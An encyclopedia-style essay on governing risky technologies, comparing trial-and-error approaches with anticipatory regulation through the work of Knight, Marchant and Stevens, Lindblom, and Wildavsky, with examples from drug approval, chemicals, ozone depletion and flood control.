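# Trial and Error versus Anticipatory Regulation of Technological Risk

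## Acting before harm and acting after it

Trial and error and anticipatory regulation are two ways for a society to manage a technology whose dangers it does not yet fully understand. Under trial and error, people use the technology, watch for what goes wrong and adjust their next step. Under anticipatory regulation, a government restricts, tests or licenses the technology before it has done any damage. Software companies mostly use trial and error. They release an early "beta" version that they know contains bugs and fix the bugs as users report them. Drug companies work under anticipatory regulation. In the United States, they may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence from their trials. Few people would want to swap these two arrangements. The argument is mostly about newer technologies, for which nobody is yet sure which approach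 is better. At various times these have included industrial chemicals, nuclear reactors, genetically engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI).

A society that lets a technology spread may learn of a danger only after people have been hurt, while one that holds the technology back loses any benefits it would have brought, which may include saved lives.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

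Some of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "risk". In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight pointed out that people use it both for chances they can measure and for chances nobody can. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty". Knight was trying to explain why competition does not eliminate profits, but the distinction applies easily to safety too. According to Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight*, people can insure against an outcome whose probability they can determine. A car insurer can set premiums from records of many past crashes without knowing which customers will crash this year, but the first firm to sell a new kind of material has no such records.

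In practice the two approaches overlap. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, give the example of nanomaterials, which engineers build at the scale of billionths of a metre. Toxicologists can often estimate an ordinary chemical's toxicity fairly well from its molecular structure. Models that do this fail for most nanomaterials, because their toxicity also depends on properties such as particle size and surface area. Even for chemicals long studied in the laboratory, toxicity estimates can be uncertain. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates for dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic pollutants, that differ by a factor of 1,600 depending on the analyst's assumptions, even though they are based on the same experiments.

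Ignorance goes further than uncertainty, because nobody has thought of the hazard at all. The European Environment Agency (EEA), an agency of the European Union, reviewed a century of environmental and health hazards, and the first of its twelve lessons was that governments should respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk. The usual example is chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that turned out to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Conventional risk analysis did not predict that effect.

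A hazard can also change category as evidence comes in. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) use asbestos to distinguish precaution from prevention, two words that people often treat as synonyms. Acting against asbestos in the 1930s, when doctors suspected harm, would have been precaution, but by the 1990s they knew of the harm, so acting against it was prevention.

### Four approaches

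Marchant and Stevens sort the ways of governing a new technology into four types. Risk analysis and precaution act before harm happens, and liability and resilience act after it.

In risk analysis, regulators use the best available data to estimate how likely and how bad a harm would be, then reduce the danger to a level that is acceptable under some decision rule, such as a comparison of costs and benefits. They usually handle new industrial chemicals this way. Scientists test a chemical on cells and animals and estimate how much of it people will encounter, and the regulator sets limits accordingly. The method lets officials compare very different dangers on one scale and deal with the worst first. Its weakness is that much of the data it needs tends to be missing for new technologies.

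Precaution restricts a technology until somebody has shown that it is safe enough. Its best-known form is the precautionary principle, which has many wordings. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The rule that a company must establish a medicine's safety before selling it works this way, although the FDA also weighs benefits against dangers. Marchant and Stevens offer a purer case, experiments that make the H5N1 influenza virus more contagious. Nobody could recall such a virus if it escaped. Their two main complaints about precaution as governments have practised it are that it usually leaves out the harm of going without the technology, and that its supporters have mostly declined to specify how much suspicion should trigger a restriction or what evidence should lift one.

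Liability lets people proceed and makes them pay for the damage they cause. Courts already handle road accidents this way, and Marchant and Stevens expect the same treatment to suit self-driving cars. Liability deals with injuries that have actually occurred, compensates the victims, and gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. But the victim has to prove the cause. Someone whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes would need to work out which of many manufacturers made the ones they inhaled, then persuade a court that the nanotubes caused the damage, without any studies of human populations. If the illness took decades to appear, the firm might no longer exist. For asbestos workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, no award came close to making up for the loss. Marchant and Stevens note that courts can also hold firms liable wrongly, as when makers of silicone breast implants paid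 for illnesses the implants had not caused.

Resilience is the capacity to cope with unforeseen harm once it appears, and to recover and learn from it. In a product recall, for example, somebody notices that a product is injuring people, and an authority takes it off the market before it injures many more. Marchant and Stevens distinguish two parts of resilience. For an electricity company facing a storm, these are how few households lose power and how quickly the company reconnects those that do.

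This last approach blurs the line between before and after, since a recall works only if someone has set up the monitoring and the legal powers in advance. It belongs on the "after" side because its measures take effect only when something has gone wrong. Marchant and Stevens also divide the four approaches into permissive and prohibitive, but that division fits less well and is less useful than the one by timing. They class liability as prohibitive, although by their own account it does not suppress products that turn out to be harmless.

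They argue in their article for relying more on resilience and less on prediction. But according to a summary from their law school, the ASU College of Law, resilience should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution.

### From a ban to no rule at all

Regulators rarely rely on one approach alone. The table lists the instruments between banning a technology and ignoring it, from most to least restrictive.

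| Instrument | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may develop or use the technology | The moratoria that some campaigning organisations want for synthetic biology |
| Licence | Each operator needs permission, usually with conditions | US hazardous-waste sites, whose operators must carry insurance and set money aside for later problems |
| Pre-market test | The seller must provide evidence of safety before the first sale | New medicines |
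| Standard | Anyone may proceed within a fixed limit | US air-quality standards, which the regulator must review every five years |
| Monitoring | Sales go ahead while someone watches for harm, ideally with the power to order a recall | Surveillance of medicines and medical devices already in use |
| Compensation | No restriction on use, but whoever causes damage pays for it | Lawsuits over asbestos |

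Regulators combine action before harm with action after it, and those with weak powers at one stage tend to rely more on the other. According to Marchant and Stevens, the US Department of Agriculture loses its authority over a genetically modified crop once it has approved it for sale. They think this probably makes the department too cautious beforehand, since it cannot undo a mistake. The FDA began with strong powers before a product went on sale and weak ones afterward, when it often could do little more than name a dangerous product and hope that the manufacturer would withdraw it. Legislation has since given it more power over products already on the market.

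A single product can also move along the range as knowledge accumulates. Between 2014 and 2016 the European Medicines Agency ran a pilot in which a drug would go first to a small group of patients with a serious need, and then to more patients if further trials and data from ordinary use supported it. The agency judged the pilot a success, though it had turned down most of the proposals it received. Germany's institute for quality in health care objected that neither the agency nor the industry had explained how data from ordinary use could support reliable conclusions about benefit and harm. The dispute matters beyond medicine because any plan to allow a product first and check it later depends on the checks being good enough.

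Rules can be provisional in the same way. In 1990 California required that 2 per cent of each large carmaker's sales be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, rising to 10 per cent by 2003. The state committed to reviewing the programme every two years and eventually relaxed the requirement.

Precaution and resilience have more in common than the usual debate suggests. Florin (2018), in *Resilience to Unexpected Impacts of Emerging Risks*, lists monitoring as a separate strategy, for use until people know more about a danger. She adds that when little is known and the possible harm is severe, both precaution and resilience can keep important decisions reversible. Europe tends to rely more on precaution, and the United States more on liability.

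### False alarms and missed dangers

A regulator deciding under uncertainty can err by restricting something safe, which is a false alarm, or by allowing something harmful, which is a missed danger. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, but the plain names are safer because writers on drug regulation disagree about which is which. The essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* uses "type I" for approving a harmful drug, while Creators' *FDA Policies Kill*, an opinion column, uses it for rejecting a good one.

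Both pieces are hostile to the FDA and make the same point about publicity. When an approved drug kills a child, the child can be identified, the parents give interviews, and reporters can trace the death to the officials who signed the approval. When a child dies because a drug is still awaiting approval, the parents and even the doctor may never learn that the drug exists. Mistaken approvals therefore produce feedback, meaning information that reveals an error to people who could correct it, while mistaken delays produce very little. Officials respond by delaying approval. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because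 of how the speed would look if anything went wrong.

Miller's account is weak evidence because it is one official's memory and he later became a prominent critic of the agency, but it fits with other sources. The FDA's *Alexander Schmidt*, a short biography of the commissioner who left in 1976, describes frequent congressional hearings into the agency's operations and policies in his time. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) concludes that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves compared with harm from drugs it withholds, and that the wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

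The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Organised and vocal people with AIDS made the harm of withholding drugs visible enough to embarrass the FDA. A missed danger is conspicuous only when the harm comes quickly and people can trace its cause. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers lead in petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, which slowly harmed large populations while warnings went unheeded for a long time.

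Estimates of how often regulators raise false alarms or miss real dangers depend heavily on how one counts. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the EEA's 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They accepted four as false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. Their demanding test required that a government had imposed a measure and that later science showed with high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the suspected danger was absent. About a third of the 88 cases involved real dangers, and they excluded roughly another third because the science remained unsettled. The list came largely from published complaints, so it probably under-represents false alarms whose losses nobody noticed. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with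 missed dangers.

Hansen and Tickner count swine flu as a false alarm, because the government acted against a threat that proved less serious than it had feared. Miller counts it as a missed danger, because the vaccine that the FDA approved against the flu left a small number of people temporarily paralysed. Both are right, because the vaccine was an emergency measure that carried its own risks.

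### A short chronology

The modern argument began with a 1959 article on public policy, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", in which the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps that officials can revise. In the 1970s, disputes over nuclear power and recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another) made dangerous technology a public issue, and scientists worked for a time under restrictions based on hypothetical hazards. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, later called this a painful episode and a lesson against postponing useful experiments out of fear of dangers that nobody can quantify. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse compared those two cases with toxic chemicals, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Handbook of ways to cope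 with technological risks*, reported that Morone and Woodhouse had found more success than failure, and that the quarrel over recombinant DNA had faded once scientists agreed on the dangers and how to limit them, which had not happened with nuclear power. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky claimed that people discover safety largely through trial and error. The precautionary principle gained ground in the 1990s. Its supporters met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998 to define it better, and it has since entered many European laws and dozens of environmental treaties, though it has little standing in US law. The latest case is AI, which Marchant and Stevens chose in 2017 as their example of a technology best left to resilience, with early detection and "kill switches", on the ground that its gravest dangers were "diffuse and distant". In *AI Exposure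 Scores* (2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues borrow the idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens and apply it to AI's effects on employment. They argue that measures of which jobs AI could affect are poor forecasts, and that governments should prepare protections for workers that would be worth having whichever forecast came true.

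## Lindblom's case for deciding in small steps

Charles Lindblom, who taught at Yale, took the examples in his 1959 article from ordinary government business such as inflation, pensions and juvenile crime, rather than from dangerous technology. But he was asking how people can act sensibly when they cannot predict the results, and later defenders of trial and error, including Wildavsky, built on his answer.

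According to Gregory's summary of his work, Lindblom thought that the standard models of rational policy-making grossly misrepresented what governments do. He also claimed that governments are often right to ignore those models. He used "muddling through" as the name of a method he thought there were good reasons to use, though the phrase sounds apologetic.

### One problem, two methods

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, Lindblom (1959) described two ways an official could set policy on inflation.

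In the first, the official lists every value that inflation affects, such as full employment, reasonable business profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. The official ranks these values, which means finding out how much of each the public would give up for a given amount of another. The official then lists every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets to removing all public controls, uses economic theory to predict each policy's effects, and picks the one that achieves the most value overall. Lindblom called this the "root" method because the official starts again from fundamentals each time.

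In the second, the official starts with one fairly simple goal, keeping prices level, perhaps qualified by one or two others such as full employment, and disregards most other values. The official considers a handful of policies, most of them familiar from earlier disputes and close to what the government already does. Theory is too imprecise to show which is best, so the official looks at the results of similar small changes in the past. One policy may hold prices steadier at some risk to jobs, while another protects jobs but lets prices rise a little. By choosing between them, the official also decides, for now, how much unemployment to accept for steadier prices. The official expects the policy to achieve only part of its goal, and expects to return to the problem before long. Lindblom called this the "branch" method, or "successive limited comparisons", because each decision grows out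 of the existing situation.

A teaching page, University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, sets out the contrast in five points, which the table paraphrases.

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Officials settle their values first and study policies afterward | Officials choose values and policies together |
| Ends and means | Officials fix the ends, then look for means | Ends and means are hard to separate, so that procedure often fails |
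| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen end | Analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about what it is for |
| Scope of the analysis | Every important factor | A few factors, with important outcomes, alternatives and values left out |
| Theory | Officials rely on it heavily | Comparison with past steps mostly replaces it |

Although people can agree on something foolish, Lindblom treated agreement as the test of a good policy because people can often agree on a policy when they disagree about its purpose. In a later paper he gave the example of a group whose members support a sales tax for quite different reasons. Under the root method, they would have to settle those reasons before they could say whether the tax was any good.

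Lindblom admitted that leaving out important consequences looks shocking. In a passage from his 1959 article, reproduced on a blog as *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), he answered that analysts using the root method also leave things out, because nobody can include everything. He argued that their omissions are accidental, whereas someone using the branch method can choose what to omit and defend the choice.

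### Why the root method is impossible

Lindblom thought that nobody can carry out the root method of exhaustive analysis on complex problems, and that carrying out part of it does not reliably produce better decisions than a simpler method would. This objection is more basic than the common complaint that exhaustive analysis costs too much, which would imply that governments should do as much of it as they can afford.

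Two years later, Lindblom (1961) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, using the US federal budget, then about $70 billion, as his example. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings to many thousands more. He doubted that any person or committee could understand the budget well enough to make the thousands of comparisons a real overview requires, even if those pages contained all the relevant facts, which they did not. Dividing up the work helps, but somebody still has to coordinate the parts. Subordinates sometimes misrepresent the facts to their superiors, and each subcommittee acquires goals of its own. Lindblom thought a person would do better to flip a coin for some problems.

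Even with more brainpower, officials would still have trouble deciding which values to pursue. Elections rarely give them clear instructions, because voters choose a candidate who holds many positions and most policy questions never come up in the campaign. People also disagree about which goals are ends in themselves. One person wants lower taxes for their own sake, and another wants them as a way to reach full employment. They can pass a tax cut together, but may never do so if they first have to agree on why. Even a single person often cannot state their values in advance. Few people can say how much inflation they would accept in return for a given fall in unemployment, though they can choose between two actual policies that offer different amounts of each. Lindblom compared them to a car buyer, who may not think about a car's looks until they start comparing models.

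The third obstacle is a lack of theory. In the article's discussion of this point, available online as *Succession of Comparisons (5b)* (2012), Lindblom used the example of juvenile delinquency. A comprehensive policy would require a theory of how education, housing, recreation, employment, race relations and policing all affect young people's behaviour, which no scholar had. To choose between two procedures for juvenile courts, officials need to know only how the results would differ, and they can estimate that from what followed similar changes in the past. He also complained that economists could not predict the effects of restricting business mergers, which some administrators needed to know. They could predict that an economy without money or prices would waste resources, but no administrator needed that prediction. He conceded that theory was more adequate in a few areas, such as monetary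 policy.

This negative half of Lindblom's case has held up well. In *Incrementalism*, a retrospective on the article, Bendor (2015) judges that the evidence for the limits of individual minds and for the effect of conflicting preferences on policy has grown stronger since 1959. Computers have made large calculations much easier, but faster calculation does not settle disagreements about goals.

### Who catches the mistakes

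Even if the root method fails, the branch method may not work. An official who ignores most consequences will make mistakes, so Lindblom needed to explain how anybody would find and correct them, and he gave two answers.

Lindblom argued that officials who decide in a series of small steps avoid serious and lasting mistakes, though not all mistakes. An official who has already taken several steps knows something about what another similar step will do, and each new step shows whether the last prediction was right. Because no step is meant to settle the problem for good, the official does not need to forecast far beyond what anyone knows. When a step turns out badly, the official can often fix it fairly soon, because the next decision is not far off.

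Lindblom's other answer was what he called "partisan mutual adjustment", in which many groups pursue their own interests and adjust to one another's moves, and nobody plans the overall result. When one agency neglects something, another agency or a pressure group has reason to notice, so nearly every interest has what he called a "watchdog". For example, no part of the US government made an overall policy on the distribution of income, but one emerged from the dealings of farm groups, labour unions, school boards, tax authorities and many government departments.

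Lindblom gave an example he called only slightly hypothetical. A president and his advisers propose a large highway-building programme to strengthen national defence, reduce congestion and promote economic development. They ignore its effects on road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, homes and recreational areas in its path, and church attendance. When the plan reaches Congress, representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities demand changes and get some. Other groups later press their case with the officials who carry out the programme. Years afterward, churchmen realise that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back, which Lindblom said they can do without ever connecting the fall in attendance with the highways.

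Lindblom wrote that the watchdogs can anticipate and prevent an injury as well as react to damage, and that small changes make anticipation easier because other groups can guess what a familiar kind of move will do. His theory therefore includes some action before harm. In anticipatory regulation, a single authority has to foresee everything, whereas Lindblom relies on the foresight of many parties, each watching its own interests.

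Lindblom developed this idea in two books of the 1960s. He argued that decisions involving many independent organisations are more rational and balanced than those of a centrally led system, according to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*. Political writers had usually defended such arrangements as a protection against the abuse of power, and Lindblom added that they produce better policy.

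Lindblom acknowledged that one agency might destroy something valuable before another could act to protect it, and he did not claim that every watchdog was strong enough. He replied that important values can get lost under any form of organisation, including central planning. That is a fair comparison between two ways of running a government, but it is less reassuring when the loss is permanent, because later steps cannot repair it. Some people also have no watchdog, such as the patients who died waiting for an unapproved drug, who had very little influence over the FDA until people with AIDS organised.

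### Two refinements

In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke renamed the branch method "disjointed incrementalism". It is incremental because the policies under discussion differ only a little from existing ones, and disjointed because many people analyse them in different places without a common plan. They also gave more weight to the point that policy-makers usually try to get away from a known evil and seldom aim at an ideal, which the inflation example hardly shows.

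More important for technology, Braybrooke and Lindblom limited where the method applies. They classified decisions by the size of the change and by how well the people deciding understand it. When the change is small and well understood, something like the root method can work. Lindblom's 1961 paper quotes an operations researcher who similarly said that mathematical models could capture most of what mattered about traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but almost nothing of what mattered in a major foreign policy decision. Disjointed incrementalism is for small changes that are poorly understood. Braybrooke and Lindblom had no formal method to recommend for large changes that are poorly understood, such as wars and revolutions.

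In "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), Lindblom separated two ideas that his readers, and sometimes he himself, had treated as one. Changing policy in small steps is a kind of politics, while leaving things out of an analysis is a kind of thinking, and neither requires the other. A legislature can study a small change for years or go to war after an afternoon's debate. He then described three kinds of incomplete analysis. The simplest considers only policies close to the present one. Disjointed incrementalism adds further shortcuts, such as ignoring some consequences and relying on other people to catch them. "Strategic analysis", the broadest kind, covers any thoughtful choice of shortcuts, and Lindblom now made this the goal. He reasoned that analysis will be incomplete anyway, so analysts should choose their shortcuts carefully. He also saw a use for speculating about distant and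 radical alternatives, as a supplement to studying small ones.

By then Lindblom had also become less optimistic about mutual adjustment. He thought it worked tolerably on everyday questions but much less well on the largest ones, such as the distribution of wealth or the power of corporations, because these were hardly debated.

### The critics

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, wrote an early reply, "Muddling Through: Science or Inertia?" (1964). He thought Lindblom had given officials an excuse for doing very little. Dror argued that small changes are good enough only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same.

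Lindblom replied in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one, partly because small changes provoke less resistance. A programme that grows by 5 per cent a year, for example, doubles in about 14 years. He blamed the slowness of American government on the many people in it who can veto a proposal. *Lindblom's Lament*, an essay on his work, points out that he devoted his career to attacking the demand that policymakers find a new optimum each time conditions change, but spent very little time on the opposite case, in which nobody changes anything. Dror's conditions still apply despite Lindblom's reply, because when a problem or a technology is new, officials have no record of similar steps to compare.

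In "Mixed-Scanning" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that small steps may go round in circles, or scatter in many directions and get nowhere. He also thought large decisions set the terms for small ones. For example, the United States roughly doubled the share of its national income that went to defence when it entered the Korean War, and later made only small changes around the new level. Etzioni proposed combining two kinds of search, like a weather satellite with one camera that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that examines the parts that seem to need attention.

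Lindblom's later position is close to Etzioni's, because strategic analysis allows an occasional wide view. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The same problem arises in local search, a computing technique in which a program starts from one solution, tries small changes and keeps those that help. The program can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Programmers often restart the search from other points to avoid this, which is a crude version of Etzioni's wide camera.

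Paul Schulman argued in "Nonincremental Policy Making" (1975) that some projects cannot be done on a small scale. His main case was the American space programme. Half the money for a Moon landing would not buy half the benefit. Such projects need a large commitment before they yield anything, so a cautious first step may only waste money.

A defender of Lindblom can reply that a large commitment can still leave room for small steps. NASA's goal was all or nothing, but it flew many missions before the landing, each testing something the next one needed. The defender can also argue that governments should be warier of projects that work only at full scale, because sponsors will discover a basic mistake after they have spent most of the money. But this advice does not help a government that needs such a project.

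Ian Lustick's "Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism" (1980) argues that the value of small steps depends on the kind of problem. They work badly when effects do not change smoothly with their causes. Suppose that farms around a lake let a little more fertiliser run into it each year. For a long time the water looks the same, and anyone comparing this year with last year will conclude that a bit more does no harm. Then algae take over within a few seasons, and cutting the fertiliser back to last year's level does not clear them. Small steps also work badly when effects are delayed. If officials take one step a year and each takes twenty years to show its effects, they may take nineteen more before they learn that the first was a mistake.

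Lindblom's defenders can say that good analysts will look for thresholds and delays, and set up monitoring that might reveal them earlier. This is sensible and fits what he called strategic analysis, but it is a large concession, because analysts must then suspect a threshold before experience reveals it. That requires some of the theory that the branch method was meant to do without. Of the four criticisms, this one matters most for dangerous technologies, and I can find no full answer to it in the original argument.

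Bendor's verdict on the positive half of Lindblom's case is mixed. The 1959 article had more than 8,400 citations by March 2014, yet Bendor calls it a spent intellectual force in public administration, where few scholars still discuss disjointed incrementalism as a complete strategy. But the strategy's parts (local search, repeated adaptation and the use of many minds at once) are thriving in fields such as computer science and operations research, often combined with the kind of optimising that Lindblom distrusted. This is good evidence that the parts work, but mostly on problems where failed attempts do no damage, such as when a program tests delivery routes before any van is sent out.

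### From policies to technologies

Lindblom measured the size of a step by how far a new policy departs from the old one. For technology, a more useful measure is how much the world changes as a result, which can be a lot even when the policy change is small. A regulator that adds one pesticide to a list of several hundred approved ones changes policy very little. If farmers then spray it across half the country, the effects are large, and the regulator's experience with the other pesticides may be of little help in predicting them. In Braybrooke and Lindblom's terms, the decision looks like a small, poorly understood change but may turn out to be a large one.

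What counts as a small step also depends on the rules a government already has. New medicines are forbidden until a regulator approves them, so a small step is a limited trial or a sale to a few patients, whereas software is mostly free of such rules, so a small step might be a modest new reporting requirement. Lindblom's argument therefore does not favour permission over restriction. Officials can also build anticipatory regulation in small steps, as California did when it reviewed its zero-emission rules every two years.

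Lindblom's account of why small steps are sometimes safe applies more readily to technology. People need to have taken similar steps before, to see the results soon, and to be able to reverse course, and somebody with enough power has to care about whatever gets damaged. A software company that releases an update to 1 per cent of its users can often count on all these conditions. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons could not, because the damage to the ozone layer came years after people released the chemicals, and the people at risk did not know they had an interest to defend.

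Chlorofluorocarbons also show the limits of the highway example. Lindblom's churchmen could respond to empty pews without knowing the cause, but stopping the loss of ozone meant giving up particular chemicals, and scientists first had to work out which ones were responsible. Morone and Woodhouse, who later extended Lindblom's ideas to dangerous technologies, looked for ways to arrange such conditions in advance.

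## Wildavsky's case that safety comes from experience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made his name studying how governments draw up budgets, and found that they proceed by much the same small steps that Lindblom had described. In the late 1970s he began studying the dangers of technology. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he set out to explain how and why taking risks makes life safer. Lindblom had defended small steps as the best that officials with limited knowledge can manage. Wildavsky made the bolder claim that societies became safe through trial and error, and that a government which suppresses it will end up with more deaths. He was also concerned mostly with trials carried out by firms, inventors and their customers rather than by officials.

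### The argument in steps

Wildavsky relied more on examples than on deduction, and his book draws them from immune systems, reactors, lawsuits and insects. The argument they support has roughly six steps.

1. The same things do both good and harm.
2. Nobody can predict most of the dangers.
3. People discover harms, and the remedies for them, largely by using things.
4. Existing dangers go on hurting people until something better replaces them, so a rule that stops new trials preserves old dangers.
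5. A system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks.
6. A society therefore becomes safer by allowing many small trials and keeping the means to deal with whatever goes wrong.

Wildavsky's argument starts from what he called the "axiom of connectedness", the idea that the same objects bring both benefits and harms. Scarlett's obituary of him, *In Memoriam*, quotes his remark that "water can drown, food can poison, air can choke". Chlorine in drinking water kills germs but also forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen. If every object has both benefits and harms, a government cannot make people safe by sorting things into good and bad and banning the bad ones.

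Wildavsky supported the second step with an informal survey. In Social Thought's *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview about the book, he said he had asked many people whether anyone had predicted the important changes of his lifetime, such as computers, nuclear warfare and feminism, and found that nobody had. H. G. Wells, however, put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Most regulators also don't need to predict changes this large. An official may suspect that a new solvent damages the liver because similar solvents do.

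The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepted the first two steps of Wildavsky's argument but objected to his inference that, since people keep introducing new hazards and society keeps getting safer, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short answered that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that governments' monitoring of public health deserves part of the credit for the improvement. The inference has a further gap, because even if new technologies have made people safer on the whole, some may have done great harm, and a society that had stopped those few would be safer still.

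The fifth step is the "rule of sacrifice". Wildavsky thought that a system loses its ability to adapt if a government protects its parts from risk. An economy, for instance, stays healthy partly because badly run firms go bankrupt, and a state that rescues every large firm endangers the economy. The same reasoning explains why engineers install backup parts. But Short pointed out that backups help only if they fail independently. Two emergency pumps in the same basement, for example, could both fail in the same flood.

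### Trial without error

Wildavsky called the opposite policy "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until it is known to be safe. He used the phrase in a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident seemed to refute an article he had recently published, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All".

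Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, replied that demanding a guarantee of safety before use would rule out everything new and many old things. To guarantee that a machine is harmless, someone has to exclude every way it might hurt people. That list is endless, and much of the necessary information comes only from running the machine, which the demand forbids. He thought the steam engine would never have met this standard. Engineers have to build early models, which are rarely reliable, to learn how to make better ones.

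Wildavsky also made a milder version of the argument, in which the rule only makes trials more expensive. Fewer people then try something new, and hazards that a new product might have reduced continue.

The strict version of Wildavsky's argument is sound, but it is hard to find a government that has adopted the policy it refutes. The nearest American example is probably the Delaney clause, which prohibited most cancer-causing food additives. Short reports Sheila Jasanoff's finding that this zero-risk approach proved impractical and that a consensus formed around using the most stringent standards for carcinogens instead. The main American law on industrial chemicals, passed in 1976, required manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new one but did not generally require them to test it first, although Wildavsky told Social Thought that trial without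 error was the standard for new chemicals. Even the FDA lets companies try unproven medicines on small groups of volunteers. The milder version does apply to real rules, but it is a matter of degree, and settling it takes evidence about how much each rule prevents and delays.

Wildavsky also objected to the compromise of estimating a danger and then erring on the side of caution. He argued that a risk assessment already gives extra weight to terrible outcomes, so adding a safety margin counts the same fear twice. The margins also multiply, so an analyst who doubles each of ten factors in a calculation ends up about a thousand times above the best estimate. An article on risk that he wrote with Adam Wildavsky for Econlib describes the imaginary person whom the EPA used in setting limits on factory emissions. This person lived within two hundred metres of the plant for seventy years, stayed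 outdoors all day, and was as prone to cancer as rodents bred to be susceptible to it. Wildavsky complained that nobody can tell from an estimate made this way how large the danger is. That is a good reason to publish the best estimate separately, though a regulator could do so and still choose a cautious limit.

### Anticipation and resilience

Reason (2007) reproduces the definitions from Wildavsky's book. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", and to learn from them how to bounce back. Wildavsky illustrated anticipation with a ban on selling certain drugs, and resilience with an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases. When AIDS appeared, nobody had a remedy ready because nobody had imagined the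 disease, but biotechnology firms that had developed for other reasons could start work on one.

These definitions combine the question of when people act with the separate question of who is in charge. A farmer who vaccinates his own cattle prevents a danger without any central mind, and so do Lindblom's watchdogs when they block a plan that would hurt them. A national disaster agency is central but acts mostly after the event. Wildavsky made prevention easier to dislike by tying it to central control.

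Wildavsky's practical advice was more moderate than his slogans. According to the Econlib article, anticipation works when people know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience needs less foresight but many general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and the ability to organise. In the book he put this in a table, which Short summarises.

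| | People know well what to do | People know little about what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is predictable** | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| **The danger is hard to predict** | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

Wildavsky favoured resilience in the two mixed cases because a preventive measure may do more harm than good. Officials who can see a danger coming but have no proven remedy may spend heavily on a measure that fails. He thought most questions about new technology belonged in the bottom right-hand corner.

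The table leaves out the size of the harm, which Wildavsky considered elsewhere. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and in his 1979 letter he wanted safeguards against the most likely and most dangerous evils, and resilience for the rest. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined institutions so fragile, or surroundings so threatening, that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe. A government in that position would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. But there is no limit to the disasters people can imagine, so a government may "err by omission", letting an avoidable evil overwhelm it, or "err by exhaustion", using up its resources on evils that never arrive.

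This describes the problem fairly, and the later table does not solve it. A danger that is hard to predict and impossible to recover from still falls under "resilience" there, which is why the possibility of ruin matters so much to the case for restriction.

### Floods, forests and witches

The idea of resilience came partly from ecology. In "Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems" (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished stability, which is how readily a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance, from resilience, which is how much disturbance it can absorb before it turns into something else. An insect population that swings between scarcity and plague is unstable, but it may be resilient enough to last for centuries.

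William Clark, who had worked with ecologists at the University of British Columbia, applied this thinking to the history of risk in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (1980). One of his examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that eats conifers. Every thirty years or more, budworms in New Brunswick multiplied, killed much of the older forest, ran out of food and died back, and a young forest grew up. In the 1950s the province's forest managers sprayed insecticide to stop an outbreak, which saved the old trees that the budworms needed. The insects spread across the province and stayed, and the managers had to keep spraying to prevent an epidemic. Clark found the same pattern in American flood control. Dams and levees stopped the ordinary floods, people moved onto land that now seemed safe, and when a flood exceeded the defences it did more damage than any before it.

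Wildavsky concluded that managers should worry less about eliminating risk and more about increasing people's ability to take it. Medicines, for example, are dangerous chemicals, but they are worth taking when doctors understand them and watch for side effects. He also wanted "soft-fail" designs, in which a mistake does limited damage.

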